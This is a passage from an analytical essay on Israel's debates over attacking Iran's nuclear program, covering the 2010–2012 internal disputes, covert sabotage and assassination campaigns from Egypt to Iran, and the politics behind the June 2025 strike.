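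Neither side could prove its case, because no one knew how many months a raid would gain. Barak's three questions suggest that he too expected a delay at best. He and Netanyahu had to show that a limited delay was worth a war with Iran and its allies. They argued that Israel would otherwise have to trust another country with its survival. That was a serious worry, but a weaker argument for attacking in 2012, when the Americans still had time to act and were improving their bombs.

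### How officials without a vote can stop a war

A security chief cannot veto a strike, but he can refuse to say that his forces are ready. In 2012 Barak told *Uvda* that a chief of staff should build the capability, say whether an operation is feasible and offer his advice, but that the government can act "against his recommendation". In the recordings he says that he and Netanyahu could not get "the combination of words" they needed from Ashkenazi, the chief of staff, and could not go to the cabinet only to have him announce that he had told them no.

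Ministers can overrule a general who thinks an attack is unwise, because weighing its political consequences is their job. It is much harder to overrule one who says the army can't carry it out, because they lack the expertise to dispute that. This helps explain why Barak and Ashkenazi still argue over which objection Ashkenazi raised. If he said the army was not ready, he used his professional authority to stop the plan. If he only advised against a strike, Netanyahu and Barak could have put the question to the cabinet and chose not to.

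Begin's chief of staff wanted the Osirak raid and was willing to tell ministers it could be done. In 2010 the chief of staff, Ashkenazi, opposed a strike on Iran and would not say that it could be done. His successor, Gantz, told Netanyahu and Barak that it could, but his account of the risks put off two ministers. The security chiefs still needed ministers who were open to persuasion to stop a strike. In June 2025 the chiefs went along with Netanyahu, and Israel struck Iran.

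The chiefs also took their case to the public. On 6 January 2011, his last day at Mossad, Dagan invited a group of journalists and attacked Netanyahu's talk of war. That May he told a conference in Jerusalem that a strike would be "a stupid thing", and in 2012 he repeated his warnings on American and British television. *Israel's Security Nexus as Strategic Restraint* traces this freedom to speak to 2003, when Ariel Sharon, then prime minister, had the serving head of Shin Bet explain government policy in a public speech. Later prime ministers also used the chiefs' prestige to defend unpopular decisions. This gave the chiefs a public audience, which they kept when they disagreed with the government.

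Some of their colleagues disapproved. Yadlin called Dagan's statements unethical and said Dagan should have resigned if he felt so strongly. Efraim Halevy, a former head of Mossad who shared some of Dagan's worries, complained that the public treated former chiefs as above politics although they answered to nobody. Some of the chiefs who spoke out also had political ambitions. Katz noted that Ashkenazi was planning a political career and that Dagan had founded a group to change Israel's system of government, though Diskin had no known political plans.

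Barak complained that the dissenters weakened Israel's pressure on other governments. Katz suggested the opposite might be true, since a former head of Shin Bet who called his leaders messianic made an attack sound more likely. The dissent had a clearer effect in the United States. Barak later conceded that it had hardened opposition there to an Israeli attack. Polls at the time showed that most Israelis opposed attacking without American support.

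### How Washington held Israel back

Barak and Netanyahu knew that some of the security chiefs were speaking to American officials "on a daily basis". The Obama administration used the chiefs' opposition to a strike. In July 2012 an Israeli newspaper, citing American sources, reported on its front page that Israel's military and security chiefs all opposed a strike. President Shimon Peres, who had received a medal from Obama the month before, then spoke out against Israel acting alone, much as he had in his letter to Begin in 1981.

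American officials also tried to delay an Israeli strike. Gary Samore, an adviser to Obama, told Sobelman that senior officials visited Israel every two weeks, reasoning that Israel could not attack while one of them was on his way. The ambassador, Daniel Shapiro, described gaining "three weeks at a time". General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, publicly doubted that Israel could destroy the program and said he did not want to be "complicit" in an attack. Panetta showed Barak a secret video of a new bomb designed to penetrate deep fortifications. Barak remained sceptical that Obama would use it, but he acknowledged that American plans had improved enormously, which probably made him more willing to wait.

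Washington never threatened to abandon Israel or review the alliance. Its pressure worked partly by strengthening Israeli generals and ministers who already had doubts. Eran Lerman, Netanyahu's deputy national security adviser at the time, writes in Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Led to the Strike Against Iran's Nuclear Project?* (2025) that the professionals' reservations blocked the strike, and mentions American objections in brackets. That order of importance seems right for 2010 and 2011. Washington mattered more in 2012, when the exercise and the American election determined the timing.

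### Whether it was a bluff

Netanyahu and Barak may have been more interested in threatening a strike than in carrying one out. Porter argues that the 2010 order was a political signal, since everyone in the room knew that Israel had no realistic way of stopping Iran's enrichment. Pardo told *Uvda* that an order to start the countdown could mean that Netanyahu really intended to attack, or that he wanted someone in the United States to hear of it and act. Pardo thought that if it was a deception, only one or two people knew.

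Israel wanted the Americans to worry, and Barak assumed they were watching the preparations. In late 2011 American intelligence reportedly detected Israeli aircraft entering Iranian airspace, and Washington sent a second aircraft carrier to the region. Barak told Panetta in January 2012 that Israel was discussing a strike, and later told Israeli radio that a decision was "very far off". An Israeli military analyst later wrote that some of the alerts were meant to get the United States and Europe to put more pressure on Iran.

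Yaakov Amidror, the national security adviser, believed that Netanyahu and Barak were serious. The meeting of the forum of eight is better evidence against a pure bluff. Netanyahu did not need to canvass doubtful ministers in private to frighten Washington, and a leak of their refusal would have weakened the threat. But the detailed account of the meeting comes from Barak, who would rather be remembered as serious. He told Sobelman that the preparations were "all real, which doesn't necessarily mean that we would have done it". This is the most believable version. The orders gave Netanyahu a real option and also put pressure on Obama, and he didn't have to choose between the two purposes until he had a majority.

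The threat of an Israeli attack helped bring about sanctions. In December 2011 the US Senate voted unanimously to penalise dealings with Iran's central bank. The European Union then banned imports of Iranian oil. Iran's crude exports eventually fell by 60%, and its banks lost access to SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments. Burns thought that Obama would have imposed such sanctions anyway, but perhaps a year later. American diplomats also used the prospect of an attack to persuade China, Russia and India to cooperate.

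Netanyahu did not get the binding American promise to use force that he wanted. Burns said the fear of an Israeli strike also made the administration more interested in secret talks with Iran, which led to the 2015 agreement limiting its nuclear program. Dagan blamed Netanyahu for the agreement, saying his threats had driven the Americans to look for a deal. Netanyahu called the deal a "historic mistake".

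## Sabotage and assassination as alternatives to air strikes

Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, could oppose bombing Iran in 2010 because his agency was already secretly damaging the country's nuclear program. Israel had used sabotage and assassination since the 1960s, against Egypt's rocket program, Iraq's reactor and then Iran's enrichment plants. Its governments have admitted to few of these operations. Most accounts come from anonymous Israeli officials, who tend to stress the damage, and from the governments under attack, which tend to play it down.

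### Egypt's rocket engineers

In July 1962 President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced successful tests of missiles that could reach anywhere in Israel, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles*. Egypt depended on foreign engineers, mostly Germans, to build them. Mossad had not anticipated the missiles. Its director, Isser Harel, sent teams across Western Europe to frighten the engineers into leaving, and to hurt some who stayed.

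The best evidence on the results of Mossad's campaign against Egypt's missile program is a study written for the agency in 1982, which the Israeli journalist Amir Oren (2022) described after its release. Some of the attacks wounded secretaries and laboratory assistants instead of engineers. The campaign was hugely expensive and pushed spying on Arab states down Mossad's list of priorities. Nasser never got his missiles, but according to the study it was doubtful that the campaign had been worth it, and Oren calls its part in Egypt's failure "far from clear". Peres, then deputy defence minister, thought all along that Harel exaggerated the danger.

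Harel said he had not bothered Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion with the operational details, though he shared them privately with the foreign minister, Golda Meir. Ben-Gurion knew the mission's purpose because he had given it to Mossad, but he objected to the diplomatic damage. German reparations were supporting Israel's economy, and German contacts were helping to pay for its reactor at Dimona, while Harel was leaking hostile stories about Germans to the press. Harel challenged Ben-Gurion over this and lost. The campaign also strained relations with Austria, whose engineers worked on Egyptian military aircraft. Riegler (2016), who studied the Austrians' role, warns that historians have only partly researched the affair and still depend largely on journalists' books.

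### Iraq: sabotage, then bombing

In April 1979 saboteurs blew up parts for Iraq's Osirak reactor in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French coast, shortly before France was to ship them. France repaired the parts and shipped them about six months late. In June 1980 Yahya el-Mashad, the Egyptian scientist who headed the Iraqi program, was killed in Paris. Writers on Israeli intelligence generally attribute both attacks to Mossad, but Israel has not admitted to either.

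El-Mashad's death did little to delay the reactor. Saddam had already jailed Jafar, Iraq's leading physicist, so the killing left the program without its two most important scientists. But French engineers were building the reactor, and the uranium arrived in Iraq that summer.

Begin's government did not treat sabotage as a substitute for bombing. The air force had been planning a raid since 1977, two years before the explosion in France. When ministers discussed the reactor in 1980, some preferred sabotage, but the majority chose an air strike. They had good reason, because a delay of a few months would only postpone the start-up date they saw as their deadline.

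The delay caused by sabotage still gave Israeli pilots more time to train for the raid, whether or not anyone intended that. On the original schedule the reactor might have been ready in early 1981, though the war with Iran also held up the work. Yitzhak Hofi, who ran Mossad during both covert attacks, opposed the raid, as Dagan would oppose bombing Iran. Both men may have trusted their own agency's methods more than the air force's.

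### Iran, from Stuxnet to the Natanz explosions

USIP, the United States Institute of Peace, counts at least a dozen attacks on Iran's nuclear program since 2010 that have been widely linked to Israel. They came in two waves, before and after the years of negotiation that produced the 2015 agreement. These were the main ones:

| Date | Target | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz | Disputed: almost none to two years |
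| 2010–2012 | Four scientists killed, one injured | No estimate |
| January 2018 | Nuclear archive in Tehran | None |
| July 2020 | Centrifuge factory at Natanz | Months |
| November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons program, killed | No estimate |
| April 2021 | Power supply and centrifuges at Natanz | Up to nine months |

The attack of 2009 and 2010 used Stuxnet, a malicious computer program that the United States and Israel reportedly developed together. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) recounts that President George W. Bush thought he had two bad options, supporting an Israeli air strike or continuing with diplomacy that might not reassure Israel. He asked for a third, and his officials proposed a cyber operation. For Washington, then, Stuxnet was a substitute for an air strike and partly a way to hold Israel back.

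The estimate that Stuxnet disabled about 1,000 centrifuges comes from Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* They inferred it from IAEA reports, which implied that Iran had replaced about that many machines within a few months, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed. Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation, but they could not rule out bad manufacturing, because up to 10% of these machines broke every year anyway.

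There is disagreement about how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program. A confidential American study, reported in 2011, put the delay at one to two years. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argues that Stuxnet was neither very effective nor well timed, and may even have benefited Iran. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Albright and colleagues also found that monthly production rose while the centrifuges were failing.

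A growing stock does not prove that Stuxnet failed, because without it the stock might have grown faster. In an update quoted by the Iran Times, David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion but not the build-up of uranium. It added that the loss of centrifuges might matter more than it seemed, since Iran perhaps had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 of this type. That estimate was too low, as Iran later installed more than 18,000. The institute (2011) also found that by autumn 2011 the centrifuges were about as efficient as before the attack. Stuxnet therefore seems to have delayed the plant's growth, rather than the build-up of uranium, by two years at most. Even a modest delay mattered while Netanyahu and Barak were pressing for an air strike.

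The killings were meant to deprive Iran of expertise and to deter promising scientists from weapons work, according to ProPublica, which interviewed ten present and former Israeli intelligence officials. The United States distanced itself from the killings. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said that they were illegal and that the CIA would never have recommended them. In *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, the Institute for Science and International Security counts six scientists killed before June 2025, one more than USIP, and judges that Iran could manage the losses in the long term. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who survived an attack in November 2010, became head of Iran's atomic energy agency a few months later.

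The seizure of the archive gave Netanyahu evidence that Iran had lied about its past weapons work, but it destroyed nothing Iran needed to enrich uranium. He presented the evidence in April 2018, days before Trump abandoned the 2015 agreement. Trump had long wanted to leave the agreement, so the archive may not have changed his mind. His decision left Israel with less time. When the agreement took effect in 2016, Iran would have needed at least a year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. By 2021 it would have needed two or three months.

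USIP's *How far is Israel willing to go to undermine Iran's nuclear program?* suggests that Israel returned to sabotage because American sanctions had failed to bring Iran back to negotiations. *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, reports that the explosion of July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new plant for assembling centrifuges. Accounts disagree about the damage done in April 2021, but one Iranian member of parliament admitted that thousands of centrifuges were lost.

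Iran responded to the April explosion by raising its enrichment from 20% to 60%. In TRANSCEND Media Service's *Israel’s Attacks on Iran Are Not Working*, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group argues that sabotage and sanctions had only made the program grow, and that "only diplomacy has rolled it back". He may blame sabotage too much, since Iran was already breaking the limits of an agreement that Trump had left. But Iran began enriching to 60% within days of the attack. It could repair the centrifuges in months, and it still had the 60% uranium in 2025, when the material so alarmed Israel.

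### The covert part of June 2025

In June 2025 Mossad's work directly supported an open attack. In the first hours about 70 recruits, Iranians and citizens of other countries, attacked air-defence batteries and missile launchers inside Iran. Israeli officials told ProPublica that this allowed the air force to bomb in repeated waves without losing an aircraft. They may have overstated Mossad's role, since they were praising their own service and Israeli air strikes in 2024 had already destroyed much of Iran's air defence.

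Mossad also located the scientists whom the air force then killed. The army named 11, and the Institute for Science and International Security identified 19 dead, though it could not link all of them to weapons work. Nine of the 11 named by the army had worked on the weapons program that Iran scaled back in 2003. Minutes from the stolen archive record two of them, Abbasi-Davani and Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, discussing how to hide the remaining work.

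The institute expects Iran to recover much more slowly this time. Israel also destroyed a copy of the weapons documents and publicly threatened a much larger group of scientists. But the eleven were 60 on average and ten had held university posts, so they had probably trained successors. In a report carried by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, the French analyst Lova Rinel said that earlier killings had "delayed Iran's progress but didn't stop it". An Israeli official, Joshua Zarka, claimed in the same report that Iran would already have had a bomb without repeated setbacks.

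Covert action could not deal with Fordow, the enrichment plant inside a mountain. Israeli planners considered sending commandos to destroy its centrifuges and seize the uranium. David Barnea, the head of Mossad, thought the risk of soldiers being killed or taken hostage was far too high, and Israeli officials came to hope that American bombers would destroy the plant instead.

### Covert and open attacks as political choices

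An Israeli prime minister needs fewer people's agreement for a covert operation than for an air strike. Ministers voted on the air strikes of 1981 and 2007. In June 2025 Netanyahu, the defence minister and the chief of staff chose the date for striking Iran on a Monday, but the security cabinet gave final approval that Thursday night, Dawn reported. Mossad answers directly to the prime minister. In 2011 Netanyahu could not get a majority of senior ministers to support bombing Iran, but killings of Iranian scientists continued that July and the following January.

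American pressure can stop covert operations too. In 2000 Mossad planned to assassinate Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer whose designs Iran was using. It shelved the plan after Pakistan's president promised Bill Clinton that he would restrain Khan, a promise he did not keep.

Israeli voters usually learn of covert operations from foreign reports, sometimes decades late. *Haaretz* reported only in 1992, after Yitzhak Shamir had lost office as prime minister, that he had run the team hunting Egypt's rocket scientists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shamir Ran Mossad Hit Squad, Paper Says*. Such secrecy lasts longer than the silence that followed the strike on Syria, since a bombed building is hard to hide. It also makes it hard for voters to hold anyone responsible for a failure.

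Covert action also denies a prime minister most of the political credit. Begin could campaign on Osirak, but ThePrint reported that Israel refused to comment on Fakhrizadeh's killing. Netanyahu did take credit for the stolen Iranian nuclear archive by displaying it at a press conference, where he urged the audience to remember Fakhrizadeh's name. In June 2025, when the war was already public, the army itself published a list of those Israel had killed.

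The main advantage of covert action is that the other side can choose not to retaliate. Iran usually blamed Israel within hours, but without an Israeli admission its leaders were under less pressure to hit back. RealClearWorld's *The Risks of Covert Warfare Between Israel & Iran* (2011) suggested that Iran held back because it suspected Israel of wanting a pretext for a full attack. Foreign minister Javad Zarif partly supported this view in 2021, when he promised revenge for the Natanz explosion but added, "We will not fall into their trap." But after Israel attacked openly in June 2025, Iran fired missiles that killed 31 civilians in Israel, according to L'Orient Today.

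Open attacks have usually done longer-lasting damage than sabotage, at least to reactors. Neither Iraq nor Syria rebuilt the reactor it lost, while Iran repaired or replaced its sabotaged centrifuges within months or a couple of years. Much of the difference is that centrifuges are easier to replace than reactors, whatever destroys them. An Israeli think-tank report on the June 2025 strikes, described by The Washington Times (2025), found an "appreciable delay" but warned that Iran might now speed up secret weapons work, as Iraq had after 1981. Sabotage could substitute for bombing in Iran for about fifteen years because an enrichment program, unlike Iraq's reactor, has no start-up date, so Israel could keep renewing the delay.

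### Bennett's pinpricks and Netanyahu's large strike

Naftali Bennett, who replaced Netanyahu as prime minister in June 2021 and served for a year, described his approach to Iran as "a thousand pinpricks" of sabotage and assassination. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune contrasts this with the all-out attack that Netanyahu had wanted since 2010. Small blows suited Bennett because he led an eight-party coalition with a very narrow majority, and a vote on war might have split it. He also had no air strike ready, because Israel had not prepared one in the years after the 2015 agreement.

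In practice the two policies overlapped. Netanyahu was prime minister during almost all the operations in the table above, and he relied on small operations for twelve years while he lacked the votes, the American support or the military conditions for a large strike. He and Bennett disagreed about whether the small operations were enough.

Bennett's approach depended on Israel tracking Iran's progress so that it could strike again in time. Ynet's *Operation Narnia* reports that by spring 2025 Israeli analysts had come to doubt that they would detect early enough an order from Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, to build a bomb. This is the best argument for Netanyahu's large strike, but such a strike does not remove the need for small ones. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute, an American think tank, expected Iran to rebuild after any attack, perhaps in small hidden plants, and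 thought that Israel or the United States might need covert action and further strikes for years.

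## June 2025: Netanyahu's decision to strike Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program on 13 June 2025. By then Iran and its allies had lost much of their power to hit back, and the ministers most likely to resist Netanyahu had left the government. Israel and Iran had fought mostly in secret until the night of 13 April 2024, when Iran fired more than 100 ballistic missiles, 170 drones and dozens of cruise missiles at Israel in response to an air strike that had killed Iranian generals in Damascus.

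### From the first missiles to the planning order

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, two former chiefs of staff from the opposition, Benny Gantz and Gadi Eisenkot, joined Netanyahu's war cabinet. The Jerusalem Post (2025), which spoke to many of the participants, reports that nobody in the cabinet seriously considered bombing Iran's nuclear sites in April 2024. Defence Minister Yoav Gallant and the army chief, Herzi Halevi, wanted the hardest response to Iran. Gantz and Eisenkot feared a regional war, and Mossad head David Barnea wanted firm American support first. On 19 April Israel hit one Russian-made S-300 air-defence battery that guarded the nuclear site at Isfahan. Gantz had come to support this limited strike, but Eisenkot still opposed it. Both men left the government in June 2024.

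In September 2024 Israel crippled Hezbollah and killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah. Iran fired more than 200 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October. On 26 October Israel destroyed Iran's four remaining S-300 systems, hit about a dozen other air-defence and missile-production targets, and bombed one nuclear-related building at Parchin. Gallant and Halevi had argued for sparing the rest of the nuclear program to keep President Joe Biden's support. Netanyahu, who had been among the more hesitant leaders a year earlier, was now the most willing to use force.

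On 5 November Netanyahu dismissed Gallant and replaced him with Israel Katz, a Likud loyalist without senior military experience. Americans elected Donald Trump the same day. Netanyahu later said that in November he had ordered the defence chiefs to eliminate Iran's nuclear program, according to Ynet's *Netanyahu*. In December Bashar al-Assad fell, and the Israeli air force destroyed what remained of Syria's defences, which opened a route to Iran. *The untold story of the Iran war* (Ilnai, 2025) reports that by the end of December Israel's leaders were arguing only about when to attack.

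Israel had several reasons to delay an attack on Iran. Hezbollah was still firing hundreds of rockets a day in late October 2024, and its ceasefire, agreed in late November, took months to settle. Netanyahu also needed Biden's and Trump's help to secure a hostage deal with Hamas, which he got in January 2025. Israeli officials were almost sure that Trump would approve an attack by mid-2025. A government that expected an Iranian bomb within weeks would be very unlikely to wait for these reasons.

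### Trump's talks and the postponed date

The Israeli army finished its first plans in January 2025, and Netanyahu presented the case for war to Trump in February, according to *The Israel–Iran War*, a study by the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank. The earliest date for a strike was in April. Trump chose to negotiate instead and gave Iran 60 days to reach an agreement.

Netanyahu told Israelis that he had put off the April attack for operational reasons. Eran Lerman, his former deputy national security adviser, wrote in Jerusalem Strategic Tribune that Netanyahu delayed it because of Trump's diplomacy. Lerman's explanation is more likely, because Trump said he had asked Netanyahu to hold off.

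Israeli officials feared an agreement like that of 2015, which had let Iran keep some enrichment. Trump also surprised them on 6 May by making a truce with the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, that did not stop them from firing at Israel. The Jerusalem Post suggests that without this truce Israel might have delayed the attack or not launched it at all. That claim is hard to verify, but the truce helps explain why Israeli officials became less willing to let Trump handle Iran.

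American and Iranian negotiators met five times. Washington demanded, though not always clearly, that Iran end all enrichment, and Iran refused. Lerman thinks Israel acted because the talks were failing and Trump seemed unlikely to bomb Iran if they collapsed. Other Israeli officials feared that the talks would succeed on bad terms. Netanyahu therefore had a reason to attack whether the talks failed or produced a bad deal, so their deadlock in June cannot fully explain his decision.

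It is unclear how far Trump had agreed to the strike. Ilnai's sources describe "full coordination" and say that Trump helped deceive Iran by publicly opposing an attack. In The Jerusalem Post's account, Trump wanted more time and Netanyahu went ahead against his wishes. Lerman believes that Trump really preferred a deal, and warns against treating every public disagreement as a trick. These accounts are easiest to reconcile if Trump knew of the plan and did not stop it, but had not promised to join.

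The leaders signed the operation order on Monday 9 June. On Thursday 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, its harshest criticism of Iran since 2005. The finding gave Israel a useful justification, but it came three days after the order. Trump's 60-day deadline also expired that Thursday. That night the new army chief, Eyal Zamir, presented the final plan to the security cabinet, and the ministers approved it by a show of hands, as Zamir recalled in a speech reported by Israel National News. Pilots were already in the air when the commanders got back to their headquarters, and the first bombs fell at 2:55 a.m.

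### The "point of no return"

In an address shortly after the attack began, printed by The Jerusalem Post, Netanyahu said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs, had taken unprecedented steps to turn it into weapons, and could have one "in a very short time". A few hours earlier, he had told his ministers, "If we don't act, we simply won't be here," according to cabinet transcripts obtained by Channel 13 and described in Iran International's *Israel weighed killing Khamenei in secret war plans* (2025).

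The figure of nine bombs matched the IAEA's measurements, but it reflected only how much enriched uranium Iran had. To make a weapon, Iran still had to enrich the uranium further, turn it into metal, and build a device to detonate it.

Israel's evidence on those later steps came from its own intelligence services. The BESA Center study reports that in January 2025 military intelligence found that Iran had reassembled its "weapon group", a team of scientists working secretly on detonation, and might be able to test a bomb within months. According to Monash Lens, Israel also intercepted proof that experiments had succeeded and that Iran had obtained trigger components. Israel has not published enough for outsiders to check these claims.

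American intelligence agencies disagreed. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's director of national intelligence, told the Senate that they still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not revived the weapons program he suspended in 2003. The Israeli and American judgments could both have been correct, since scientists can do preparatory work before a leader decides to build a bomb. Such work would have shortened the time Iran needed to build one without putting it on the verge of having one.

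The Jerusalem Post concluded that the claim of a point of no return was "at least partially spin". Its sources had said shortly before the attack that Iran was still not that close. They thought the weapons work might have cut the time Iran needed for a bomb from two years to one, or even several months. Israeli intelligence had also penetrated the program thoroughly enough to follow Iran's progress. Some analysts doubted that they would see an order to build a bomb in time, but their concern was future warning.

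NIAC's *Israel Planned When and How to Strike Iranian Civilians, Leaked Transcripts Show* argues that the cabinet records show there was no imminent threat, because Netanyahu told ministers on the eve of war that Iran was within a few years of a bomb. NIAC is an Iranian-American advocacy group that opposed the war. If its account of the remark is accurate, Netanyahu gave his ministers a longer estimate than he gave the public.

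Israel's figures for Iranian missile production also changed sharply. After the October 2024 raid, Israel said it had cut production from 14 ballistic missiles a week to one, and that Iran would need a year or two to recover. By June Netanyahu was warning that Iran planned to make 300 a month, about five times the rate before the raid. A figure for planned production does not strictly contradict one for actual output, but if Iran could expand so quickly, the raid can't have achieved nearly as much as Israel had claimed.

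Israel did face a deadline for stopping Iran's nuclear program. Iran was digging new underground sites, including one at Natanz much deeper than the existing plant, and would eventually repair its air defences. According to the Jerusalem Post, the real limit was October 2025, when other governments would lose the power under the 2015 agreement to restore UN sanctions quickly. Like Barak's "zone of immunity", these limits concerned Israel's ability to stop Iran rather than Iran's ability to attack, so the strike was preventive on the definitions used here.

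### Why the security chiefs agreed

For years the Israeli army had expected that bombing Iran's nuclear plants would delay a bomb by only a few years and start a war with Hezbollah. By 2025 Hezbollah was a much weaker deterrent. "Iran has a border with Israel – Hezbollah," a former military official told Ilnai, and Israel had largely removed that threat. Iran's two missile attacks on Israel had done limited damage, and the Israeli air force had flown to Iran and back and destroyed Iran's best air defences.

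Israeli commanders had spent years preparing for a strike. After Trump left the nuclear agreement in 2018, Aviv Kochavi, then the army chief, began moving intelligence staff from work on Lebanon to work on Iran. In spring 2023 the air force set up a small team to work out how to gain control of the air over Iran. In October 2024 the planners replaced the idea of a single raid with a campaign, modelled on the sudden attacks that had killed Hezbollah's leaders. They intended to kill Iran's senior commanders and nuclear scientists in the first hour, when Iran would be least able to respond.

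Unlike Ashkenazi in 2010, Zamir was prepared to tell the ministers that the army could carry out the strike. According to The Yeshiva World's *May God Help Us*, officials told the ministers on 12 June to expect hundreds of rockets, with dozens of accurate hits on civilian areas, and the Shin Bet warned of unrest in mixed Jewish-Arab cities. Zamir told the pilots that Iran would shoot some of them down.

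Israel had no bomb that could reach the enrichment halls at Fordow, and an official told the ministers that the plant would be destroyed "only if the U.S. attacks it". According to the BESA Center study, Israel wanted a war of 7 to 13 days and counted on American participation to help force a ceasefire. The chiefs therefore endorsed a campaign whose best outcome depended on a decision Trump had not yet made.

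The cabinet and security leadership had also changed. Gallant, Gantz and Eisenkot were no longer in the cabinet. Zamir had replaced Halevi in March 2025, and the cabinet had voted that month to dismiss Ronen Bar, the head of Shin Bet. The Jerusalem Post considers the loss of moderating voices such as Gallant and Gantz one of the largest changes, along with the feeling that Trump had betrayed Israel. The ministers' absence probably made the discussion easier for Netanyahu. But Gallant had been restrained in 2024 mainly to protect relations with Biden, who was no longer president. Barnea, who had always insisted on American support, still headed Mossad and helped plan the attack. Opposition leaders backed it once it began. Military conditions therefore seem to have mattered more than the departures, though nobody can know what Eisenkot would have argued on 12 June.

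Hours before the attack, an Israeli television reporter said that Zamir and the air force commander, Tomer Bar, had firmly told Netanyahu that Israel could not act alone. Ilnai presents the report as part of a deception run by the Prime Minister's Office, which fed false reports to journalists, especially those not on Netanyahu's side. It is therefore poor evidence of dissent. Still, Lerman writes that Netanyahu prevailed "despite serious doubts raised in internal discussions", so agreement was less complete than the vote made it look.

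### The coalition crisis

Netanyahu's government nearly fell the same week. Ultra-Orthodox parties in his coalition wanted a law exempting religious students from military service. The army was short of soldiers after twenty months of war in Gaza, so the exemption angered many Israelis, and some members of Netanyahu's Likud party resisted it. The ultra-Orthodox parties threatened to join the opposition in a vote to dissolve the Knesset. An election was not due until October 2026, and polls predicted that Netanyahu would lose an early one.

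Losing office would have hurt Netanyahu personally. He had been on trial since 2020, accused of doing favours for businessmen in exchange for gifts and friendly news coverage, which he denied. His government was trying to dismiss the attorney general, who oversaw the prosecution, and he could not do that in opposition.

*How Netanyahu Prolonged the War in Gaza to Stay in Power* (Kingsley, Bergman and Odenheimer, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how Netanyahu dealt with the threat to his government. Mike Huckabee, the American ambassador, invited ultra-Orthodox politicians to the embassy and warned them that American support would weaken if the government collapsed. On 9 June, the day the leaders signed the order, Netanyahu summoned Moshe Gafni, who led one of the ultra-Orthodox parties and had no security clearance. Gafni signed a secrecy agreement, and Netanyahu told him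 that Israel would attack Iran in four days. Gafni wondered afterward whether Netanyahu was manipulating him, but he also feared wrecking a historic operation.

Early on 12 June the Knesset rejected the dissolution bill by 61 votes to 53, with Gafni's party voting against it, according to The Algemeiner's *Israel’s Knesset Rejects Vote on Dissolving Itself* (2025). Officially, the ultra-Orthodox had changed their minds because Yuli Edelstein, the Likud chairman of the Knesset's foreign affairs and defence committee, had agreed with them on principles for a conscription law. Israel Cohen, a radio host close to Gafni, told the Times that only the Iran plan had stopped them from bringing down the government. The Prime Minister's Office rejected the newspaper's investigation, as The Media Line's *NYT* reported. Gafni may well have had both reasons, since he needed the conscription deal to explain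 his vote to his followers while the attack was secret.

Israel National News reported that Edelstein said in a radio interview during the war that Israel would probably not have attacked if the bill to dissolve the Knesset had passed, because "we would not have received the support of the United States". He had an interest in saying so, since his compromise had saved the government and would look better if it had also saved the operation. The bill was only at its first stage, so passing it would not have dissolved the Knesset that day, and Netanyahu would have kept the legal power to act. But the Americans, through Huckabee, had already told the ultra-Orthodox much the same thing as Edelstein. Edelstein also said that Netanyahu was unsure of Trump's backing when he took the plan to the cabinet. If so, a defeat the day before might have led Trump to ask for another delay.

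### Survival, legacy, cover and opportunity

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The 12-Day War* argues that the attack was "less about nuclear urgency and more about political necessity", and that Netanyahu created a foreign crisis to escape domestic ones. The timing makes this unlikely to explain the whole decision. He ordered the planning seven months before the vote on dissolving the Knesset, and originally planned the strike for April. He had also survived the vote before the aircraft took off. An election was more than a year away, and any rise in his popularity might have faded by then.

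Netanyahu needed the plan to attack, even if not the war itself, because telling Gafni about it gave him a better way to hold his coalition together than any conscription compromise. Telling him also made postponing the attack again politically riskier, because Gafni would have concluded that Netanyahu had tricked him. Netanyahu's fight for political survival may therefore have helped determine the week of the attack, though not the decision to go to war. Kingsley and colleagues, who sharply criticize Netanyahu's conduct in Gaza, also describe his personal goals and the national interest as overlapping here.

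The crisis also helped conceal the planned attack. JNS's *The perfect deception* (2025) describes how the draft quarrel, Netanyahu's planned holiday and his son's wedding on 16 June all made an attack look unlikely, which helps explain why Iran was surprised. This does not mean that Netanyahu staged the crisis. If he had controlled the quarrel, he would not have had to share a military secret with Gafni to end it.

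Netanyahu persisted out of concern for his place in history. Nadav Strauchler, a former adviser, called Iran "his life's mission" in Michigan Public's *Israel was once deterred from striking Iran* (2025). The failure to prevent the Hamas attack gave him more reason to want a different legacy. In The New Arab's *Will Israel's war on Iran help Netanyahu stay in power?* (2025), Max Rodenbeck of the International Crisis Group called the domestic benefits "a cherry on top". But Netanyahu had wanted to strike since at least 2010, so ambition alone cannot explain why he managed to do so in 2025.

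Opportunity can explain Netanyahu's decision to strike. Hezbollah and Syria could no longer protect Iran, its air defences were in ruins, and the American president was unlikely to punish Israel. The same conditions explain why generals and opposition politicians, who gained nothing from Netanyahu's political survival, accepted the attack. But these conditions lasted for months and would have justified a strike in April or September as well as June. Trump's talks with Iran account for the delay after April. The end of his 60-day deadline for a deal, and a sixth round of talks planned for 15 June, largely explain the date Israel chose.

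### What Netanyahu gained

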